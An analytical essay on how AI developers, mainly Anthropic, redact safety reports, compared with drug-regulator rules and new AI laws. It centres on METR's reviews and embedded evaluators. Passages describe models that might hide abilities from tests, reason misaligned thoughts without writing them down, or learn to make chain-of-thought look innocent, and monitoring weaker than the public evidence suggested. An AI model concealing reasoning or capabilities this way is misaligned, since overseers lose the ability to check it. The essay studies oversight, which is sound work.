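Some of what Anthropic published was embarrassing. The Next Web singled out the disclosure that contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months while the filters against bioweapons were off. Anthropic also gave itself a worse safety verdict than in February, and disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of such reports, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Bad news in a report is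 some evidence that the company does not redact things merely because they are embarrassing, but it may still have left out worse news.

### How Anthropic marks and justifies its redactions

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be "very high-level". The policy's grounds for redaction "include but are not limited to" law, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Intellectual property covers any "confidential business information". The legal ground includes contracts with other companies, so Anthropic could create a ground for redaction by signing a contract that promises secrecy.

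In its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a narrower test for redactions. It had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason requires weighing the company's interest against the reader's. This is better than asking only whether a passage is secret, but Anthropic does the weighing and the secrets are its own. Anthropic made the redacted text available to technical staff and an internal "Stress-Testing Team", and planned to show it to some external reviewers. It would ask all of these reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

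Redaction marks can be uninformative. In the table of contents of an earlier risk report, Anthropic replaced one title with "[Appendix redacted]". The missing appendix sits between one on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but readers can't tell what its subject was. EMA would probably have asked which sentences in the appendix needed protection.

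Anthropic's policy does not name anyone who decides on individual redactions. The company's experts draft each risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report and can complain, anonymously if they like, that the public version misleads. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's board and have no financial stake in the company, has also had the power to ask for an external review of any risk report and to veto the choice of reviewers.

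The employees are a useful check because they know what the models can do and would notice if the public version left out something important. But many presumably own shares in the company, and an employee who thinks a redaction is wrong cannot publish the hidden passage to prove it.

External review is compulsory only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the second condition a very high bar. To meet it, Anthropic would have to conclude either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI was doing the research. If Anthropic thinks its models fall short, it can redact a report heavily without having to show an outsider the full text, unless the trust intervenes.

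That condition may soon matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In this case, Anthropic let METR read the full August report, including the text withheld from the public. The next company to face the question might prefer to decide that its models are just below the threshold.

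Anthropic can also change these rules. It has issued five versions of the policy since February 2026 and publishes each with a record of the changes. Some changes, such as the trust's new powers, have strengthened outside control. EMA could suspend its publication policy too, but a drug company could not rewrite EMA's redaction rules the way Anthropic can rewrite its own.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Chinese developers

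The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts graded that evidence. The last column covers safety frameworks, which are companies' general plans for handling severe risks.

| Developer | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Published safety framework? |
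|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D | F | No |
| xAI | D | D- | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | D- | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | D- | F | No |

The grades for information sharing are only a rough guide to how much companies withhold from their safety arguments. Five of the ten indicators behind them concern voluntary commitments, such as whether the company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, and a sixth covers its stance on regulation. A company could therefore improve its grade without publishing any more test results. The last column is firmer evidence of what companies withhold. DeepSeek has not published the framework that a safety argument would apply, so anyone who wants to scrutinise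 its argument has little to start from.

OpenAI usually publishes a system card when it releases a major model. Google DeepMind publishes a shorter model card and, for some of its strongest models, a separate report on severe risks. These documents rarely contain visible redactions, because the companies leave out what they do not want to reveal. This makes the documents more pleasant to read than a redacted report but harder to check, because readers cannot see where something is missing.

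Developers sometimes release a model without a safety report, or publish the report late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. British lawmakers complained in an open letter that August. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that they wanted Google to commit to a set timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and independent organisations that tested each model. When a report is late, people start using the model before they can see the evidence about its safety. Drug companies must give EMA their study reports before it decides whether to approve a medicine.

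Meta has published more detail on how it identifies risks, which helped it rise from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's overall ranking. Z.ai is the most open of the three Chinese companies and the only one that answered the survey. The institute's reviewers attributed Z.ai's score largely to Chinese regulation, and criticised the company for deferring entirely to the government on the most extreme risks. A Chinese developer may well give officials information that it doesn't publish, in which case a low transparency grade is a poor guide to what its regulator knows.

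### California: the developer redacts, but must explain

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

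The clause on redaction has three parts.

1. **Grounds.** A developer may make redactions that are necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.
2. **Description.** The published version must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit.
3. **Retention.** The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

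The developer decides whether a redaction is necessary, and no agency checks this beforehand. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the law, for up to $1 million per violation. Because the developer must keep the full text, a court could compare it with the published version. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect an improper redaction, and the public version may not provide one.

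These grounds are narrower than Anthropic's, and the statute allows no others. A trade secret is, broadly, information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much confidential business information would not qualify. Nor can a developer withhold information just because it promised a business partner secrecy; the information must fit one of the listed grounds. However, the difference may have little effect on Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic wrote its policy as a voluntary framework that "may serve some regulatory requirements", and handles SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. The statutory rule covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the statute, so a voluntary report might fall outside it.

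California's SB 53 also has no equivalent of EMA's public-interest rule, so developers can withhold a real trade secret no matter how much the safety argument depends on it.

The bigger gap is that the law requires summaries. A developer that writes "the model performed poorly on long tasks" has made no redaction to describe or justify, while one that publishes the whole evaluation with a single number blacked out must explain that redaction. An honest, detailed developer therefore takes on more legal duties than a vague one. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter the worst summaries, but a summary can be vague and still be true.

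Some information goes only to the state of California. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California's public records law does not apply to these summaries, so a journalist cannot request them the way the Danish researchers requested study reports from EMA.

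### New York and the EU: officials can see more

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version let a developer publish its safety protocol with "appropriate redactions", meaning those needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or the privacy of employees and customers, or to keep information confidential as required by law. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could request a copy with only the redactions required by federal law. The developer would therefore have decided what the public saw, but officials could have compared the two versions at any time.

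Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to make it much more like California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The June text is therefore better read as an alternative design than as the rules developers will face.

The EU went further in giving officials the full text. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks that could spread across society. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025. Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for each such model and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time they put the model on the market, though in some cases they may submit the report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except any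 that national security law requires.

The public may get nothing, because signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under the code, the developer judges, at least at first, whether publication is necessary. A published summary should describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. The code is also voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

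| Rule | Who gets the full text | What the public gets | Who decides on redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | A framework, and summaries of risk assessments | The developer |
| New York, text of June 2025 | State officials, if they ask | A safety protocol | The developer |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | A summary, where necessary | The developer |
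| EMA, Policy 0070 (for comparison) | EMA | Full study reports | EMA, for commercial redactions |

European officials therefore see more than the public in California, which may in turn see more than the public in Europe. Only the drug regulator both publishes a nearly complete document and reads the passages withheld from the public. The AI Office could in principle do the same, since it already holds the full reports, but the code does not require it to publish them or rule on redactions.

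### How much detail should a summary contain?

None of these rules specifies how a developer should report an individual test. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in developing it. Developers can use its three-page template without rewriting their whole report.

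STREAM covers six topics: how the test relates to a real threat, how its makers built and scored it, how testers got the model to do its best, how the model performed, how people or other systems performed on the same test, and what the developer concluded. Developers can publish most of this even if they must keep the questions secret. To take an invented example, a developer might report that a test had 150 questions on a difficult laboratory step, that specialists scored 45%, and that the model scored 60% with internet access. Nobody could build a weapon from these figures, but a reader could see that the model beat the specialists and ask whether the specialists also had internet access.

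The standard helps readers check a method and shows them which details are missing. They still have to trust that the questions were hard in the right way and that the developer scored the answers properly. Someone reading a drug trial's protocol and summary tables can check about as much. The re-analysis of Study 329 showed that a mislabeled side effect can go unnoticed in such a check.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the full text

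Developers can also redact what outsiders write about them. To get access to Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could remove any non-public information from METR's published work. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, and each could approve which non-public evidence about itself the report included.

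On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had removed substantial parts of it, including much of the evidence METR considered "most informative". The missing material included indicators of algorithmic progress, analyses of what might slow development, and projections of future models' results.

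Liam Byrne chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, which was already holding an inquiry into AI. On 27 November he wrote to Anthropic and gave it a week to reply. According to Faisal, he asked the company to provide either the unredacted report or the missing material in some other form, and to explain the basis for each redaction.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and "could accelerate other AI developers". She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. She did not explain the redactions individually or claim that the material was legally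 a trade secret.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title. He recognised a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Both of White's reasons are about competitors learning what Anthropic knows, and a committee that reads a document in confidence does not pass it to competitors unless somebody leaks it. Leaks do happen, and politicians may have less practice than METR in protecting technical secrets. But Anthropic could reduce that risk, for example by letting a few members read the report at its office without taking copies. The European Ombudsman's staff settled the dispute over the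 diet drugs by inspecting EMA's files, without having to publish them.

White's argument about acceleration deserves more weight than an ordinary commercial objection. If the missing pages describe how to speed up AI research, publishing them could harm people outside the company as well as reduce its profits, which would justify some of the redactions. The argument seems weaker for an analysis of what might slow development down, and readers can't tell which redactions it justifies because the same reason is given for all of them.

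The new AI laws would have been little help to Byrne. SB 53 requires developers to describe their redactions and keep the full text, but only for documents they publish to comply with the law. This report was METR's, and Anthropic redacted it under a private agreement. A Commons committee can formally send for papers, but it has few practical ways to force a company based abroad to produce them.

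### Can AI do the redacting?

Redacting a 186-page report by hand takes time, which gives a developer an excuse to cut whole sections. Readers would lose less if software could remove only the sensitive facts. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measured how well language models do this.

They collected 514 texts, mostly emails by employees of the energy company Enron, along with government emails and student essays. They then listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from these texts and wrote 187 secrecy policies, such as one that keeps strategic business plans confidential. A model received a text and a policy and had to redact the text. Another model judged which of the facts a reader could still infer.

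This gives two scores. The security score is the share of sensitive facts that a reader can no longer infer, and the utility score is the share of harmless facts that remain. Deleting the whole text would score 100% for security and 0% for utility.

| Model and method | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, blacking out words | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5, rewriting the text once | 72.3% | 48.7% |
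| GPT-5-mini, rewriting it twice | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rewriting it twice | 68.5% | 55.8% |

At these rates, if a document had 20 sensitive facts and 80 harmless ones, blacking out words with GPT-5 would destroy 16 harmless facts and still leave about 12 sensitive ones that a careful reader could work out. Two rewrites by GPT-5-mini, the method with the highest security score, would leave about four sensitive facts but destroy 50 harmless ones. No method in the study came close to both hiding sensitive facts well and preserving harmless ones well.

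The poor result for blacking out words matters most for risk reports, because developers use black bars to redact them. If a developer blacks out its model's training compute, for example, but leaves in the older model's compute and the sentence "we used half as much again", anyone can work out the hidden figure. People who redact by hand may catch an obvious case like this, but they can easily miss one where the clues are 80 pages apart.

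These figures probably understate what AI can do now. The models in the study date from 2025, and emails between colleagues contain many hints that a formal report would either spell out or omit. But better models also help anyone trying to reconstruct hidden text. Jeon and colleagues used a fairly small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge which facts a reader could still infer. It made few mistakes when they checked it against their own list, but a rival company could use a much stronger model and combine the report with everything else the developer has published.

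A developer could run the same kind of test before publication by giving the redacted report to a strong model, asking it to infer the hidden facts, and checking which ones it gets right. The developer could also restore each redacted passage in turn and check whether the model can extract anything dangerous from it. If it can't, the developer has a good reason to leave the passage in.

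## Can outside reviewers read the full report on the public's behalf?

A developer can give an outside reviewer the full safety argument under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer checks the reasoning, asks for missing evidence, and publishes a verdict, including whether the hidden passages matter, without revealing the secrets. The public then has the reviewer's judgement as well as the developer's word, but that judgement helps only if the reviewer knows the subject, has seen enough, and is free to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

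The European Ombudsman's staff played a similar role for the diet-drug trials when they inspected EMA's files, and they had the power to demand access. But AI developers choose their own reviewers and agree the terms with them. Most of the published experience with this arrangement so far comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic.

### Four criteria for judging a redaction

Anthropic tried this in 2025, as practice for obligations it might later take on. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. The company released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

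Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria for judging them, which METR used again in March 2026 for a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Criterion | Question | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company hide, and how much? | Small passages on filtering training data, training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each with a footnote |
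| Justification | Do the stated reasons fit the hidden text? | Yes | Yes, but one label should say more |
| Balance | Is the trade-off between the company's interests and the public's reasonable? | Yes | Yes, though part of one passage could be public |
| Materiality | Does the hidden text bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Two items mattered to METR's assessment | Little influence on METR's conclusions |

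The scope criterion lets a reviewer confirm that the company has marked every cut. Readers can't check this themselves, and without that confirmation they would have to wonder at every sentence whether something had been left out unmarked. METR gave this confirmation in 2025.

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* suggested changing the label on a withheld passage from "public safety reasons" to "public safety and operational security reasons". Readers would then know that withholding the passage also protects Anthropic's own defences, which is a different interest from keeping dangerous knowledge from the public. METR also noticed that one of the four passages Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

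The materiality criterion, read literally, covers only points on which the reviewer disagrees with the developer. A hidden passage that persuaded the reviewer to agree would matter just as much to readers. In 2025 METR reported two such passages anyway. One contained estimates of effective compute, the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic had used the estimates to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Claude Opus 4, and METR considered them especially important to its own view of what Opus 4 could do. The other passage described how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended summarising them, and Anthropic added some information to the public version.

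### What a reviewer can find out

The 2025 review took nearly ten weeks, from the first draft on 20 August to the last version on 26 October. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. It asked the company to confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities, that METR knew of every feature that could make the model more capable, and that training had not rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look innocent. METR asked for permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that a false answer might show up as an inconsistency. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them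 and other staff privately.

The checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This matters because a model that learns to write acceptable reasoning may keep doing things it no longer mentions there. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. A reader of the public version could hardly have prompted this revision, because METR has never been able to publish Anthropic's answers.

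The review was weaker on verification. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify the effective compute estimates, which were among the few redacted details that mattered to its assessment. The public therefore learned that an outsider found the figures reassuring, but not whether anyone outside the company had checked them, and a developer that wanted to deceive its reviewer could probably have done so.

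Reviewers also improve the argument before it is published. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. These improvements hide how well the developer reasons without outside review. To address this, METR produced two reviews in March 2026, one of the draft it had first received and one of the revised report, with a list of the objections it had dropped.

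METR withdrew some of those objections for reasons the public can't examine. Anthropic had written that its new model was much more willing than earlier ones to help with AI safety research. METR objected that the company had not analysed the cause of the change, then withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put this kind of private information in its report, so the four criteria were applied only to the five blacked-out passages, and not to the answers to more than two dozen questions.

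### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in every review between October 2025 and October 2026. But it became much less satisfied with Anthropic's reasons, though the reviews covered different models and risks.

In October 2025 METR thought the evidence was rigorous enough to support the claim that sabotage risk was low. Its main worry was that the model might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down. In March 2026 it again agreed that the risk was very low, but was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reasonable evidence about one model, but it isn't available on the day of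 release.

METR also questioned a survey of Anthropic's staff. Three of the 16 participants first said that better tools were likely to turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said this was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, and Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could happen in that time. METR worried that the follow-up may have pressured them. The first answers were in Anthropic's public system card, so anyone could have spotted the discrepancy, but it was found by a reviewer who had a reason to compare the two documents closely.

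The May 2026 review concerned a different claim, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this", and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the company's report. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public reports of the model automating research in a key field. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no", a small error that happened to favour its conclusion.

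The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had no redactions to comment on, even though Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence. A reviewer who judges only the redactions would find nothing wrong with such a report. California's law has the same gap, because a developer that summarises instead of redacting has nothing to explain.

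Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

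In that review, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since they concern the limits of a safeguard. But someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and the review corrected this without publishing the examples.

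A newspaper could have accurately summarised each of these reviews as "METR agrees that the risk is low", but it would have missed the more useful finding about what that conclusion rests on. A conclusion that rests on models' limited ability will fail as models improve, even if nobody made a mistake. Reviewers could make this harder to overlook by giving separate verdicts on the conclusion and the argument. METR already does this in its longer reviews, which have separate columns for analytical rigour, adequacy of information and agreement.

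### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who works from a written report sees mainly what the developer thought to include. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal risk report, and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". An evaluator embedded in the company can look for evidence that nobody has written up.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such an arrangement in September 2026 and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The stated aim is for the evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with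 independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Six METR employees moved into Anthropic, where they have company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An embedded evaluator's observations are hard to repeat because another team would need its own invitation.

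### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

The first major product of this closer access was the assessment of 5 November 2026, which a British parliamentary committee later asked to see in full. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time workers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. As Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes, they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. They did see performance data for some unreleased models.

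METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. For example, if the index had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year since, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
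|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against its earlier pace. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. How worried a reader should be depends on which explanation is right, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

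The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, which on the simplest reading is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

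Readers have only part of METR's evidence, which they would need to form their own view of that 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would for a clear-cut finding, which a summary could convey with little loss. Another specialist might well weigh such uncertain evidence differently, but would have to read it first.

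METR reduced the harm from redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It says the table and remarks in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Access to the private version of the August risk report also let METR compare its wording with the public version's. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

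METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about 11 days of progress at the old pace, far less than anyone can measure.

Whether the estimate is above or below two matters because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is part of the test for whether Anthropic's models count as "highly capable", which helps decide whether an outside review is compulsory. A company in this position has a reason to describe a close result simply as below the threshold. Anthropic's sentence was defensible, since its best guess was below two. But it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was, so a reader would probably have thought the models were comfortably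 below the threshold.

The four redaction criteria concern hidden passages, so they don't cover public sentences that sound more certain than their private counterparts. Reviewers could add a fifth criterion, whether the public version expresses the same confidence as the private one. Checking this would take fairly little work, since the reviewer already has both texts, and the result would usually reveal no secrets. METR could point out that "roughly two" was the better description without publishing any of the data behind it.

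### Who could change METR's text?

Anthropic has had some power over the published text throughout these reviews.

| Published review | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review before publication, under a mutual confidentiality agreement | No changes |
| March 2026 | Redaction, and a veto on publication | METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less |
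| 20 October 2026 | Redaction of any part, and a veto on publication | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In 2025 the two sides had an informal understanding that the review before publication was meant to catch leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. In March 2026 the veto was explicit. METR attributed this to the process still being a pilot and said it wanted future agreements to cover only redaction. The review of 20 October still fell under the old terms because it had started before Anthropic announced the new ones.

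The public would never see a review that the company had blocked, so the absence of any known veto is weak evidence that the company has shown restraint. But in March Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly, at any stage, that it was reviewing the report, so people could have asked why if no review had appeared. Letting reviewers announce a review at the start is therefore a useful safeguard wherever a developer insists on a veto.

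Anthropic redacted far more in November than it had when it held a veto, probably because METR had seen more sensitive material. The earlier reviews mostly discussed the reasoning in a report that the company was going to publish anyway, whereas the November assessment drew on internal data about how its research was progressing. Better access lets a reviewer say more, but it also means the company has more to redact. The new terms protect METR's verdict but don't ensure that METR can explain it.

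Other companies have kept similar controls. METR's published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report METR had given OpenAI. Lucas Sato listed these omissions in reply to a reader's question and said that none had affected the conclusions. A list like that takes a few lines and is worth including in the report itself.

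In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside a company. METR grouped its six key findings under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. Each company approved the non-public evidence used in the public report.

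A joint report could reduce the need for redaction, because a reviewer can state that at least one of four companies has a certain weakness without naming the company. But readers then can't hold any particular company responsible, and a customer or regulator may need to know which company it is.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside evaluators should investigate the important questions themselves, not just confirm or reject developers' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for auditing, because companies' claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developer. She thinks outsiders should produce much more evidence, as scientists would in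 any new field.

Her standard for this work is evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying about what it saw, but they could use the evidence to judge difficult scientific questions for themselves.

Cotra expects three benefits. AI companies would learn from one another in enough detail to copy and test each other's safety practices, which they rarely do now because sharing privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies could help set standards, and their incentives differ because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than the companies from moving fast. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

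A clean verdict is more informative when the reviewer was likely to notice a problem. Suppose that one in ten redacted reports omits something that would change the conclusion, and that a reviewer never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer would notice such a problem 80% of the time, a clean verdict lowers the chance of a hidden problem from 10% to about 2%. If the reviewer would notice it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%, so the verdict tells readers little. Both reviewers would publish the same verdict, so readers can tell them apart only by looking at what they examined and how they reasoned.

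Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and must leave out some intellectual property. She cites METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader of its report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Readers of the November assessment of Anthropic are in a much worse position, because it leaves out most of what the evaluators found informative.

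Anthropic's general reasons for withholding information are misuse and commercial sensitivity. For the November redactions, it gave the more specific reason that the information could accelerate other AI developers, which it later repeated to the British committee. This concern conflicts with Cotra's first benefit, which is that competitors would learn what Anthropic does.

How much the two positions conflict depends on the subject. If a company publishes how it monitors its models for misbehaviour, a competitor that copies the method becomes safer but not much faster. Evidence about why a company's research has sped up, however, could show competitors how to speed up theirs. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for safeguards and alignment methods (apart from specific weaknesses an attacker could use) and weakest for the question METR investigated in November. Even there, Anthropic could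 probably have let METR publish more of the key evidence as rounded figures or trends.

Anthropic's October announcement comes close to Cotra's view. In it, the company says it will have evaluators "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk. Three weeks later, METR could share the conclusions but not most of the evidence it valued most.

### Is METR independent enough?

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

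Critics worry more about personal ties and power than about money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

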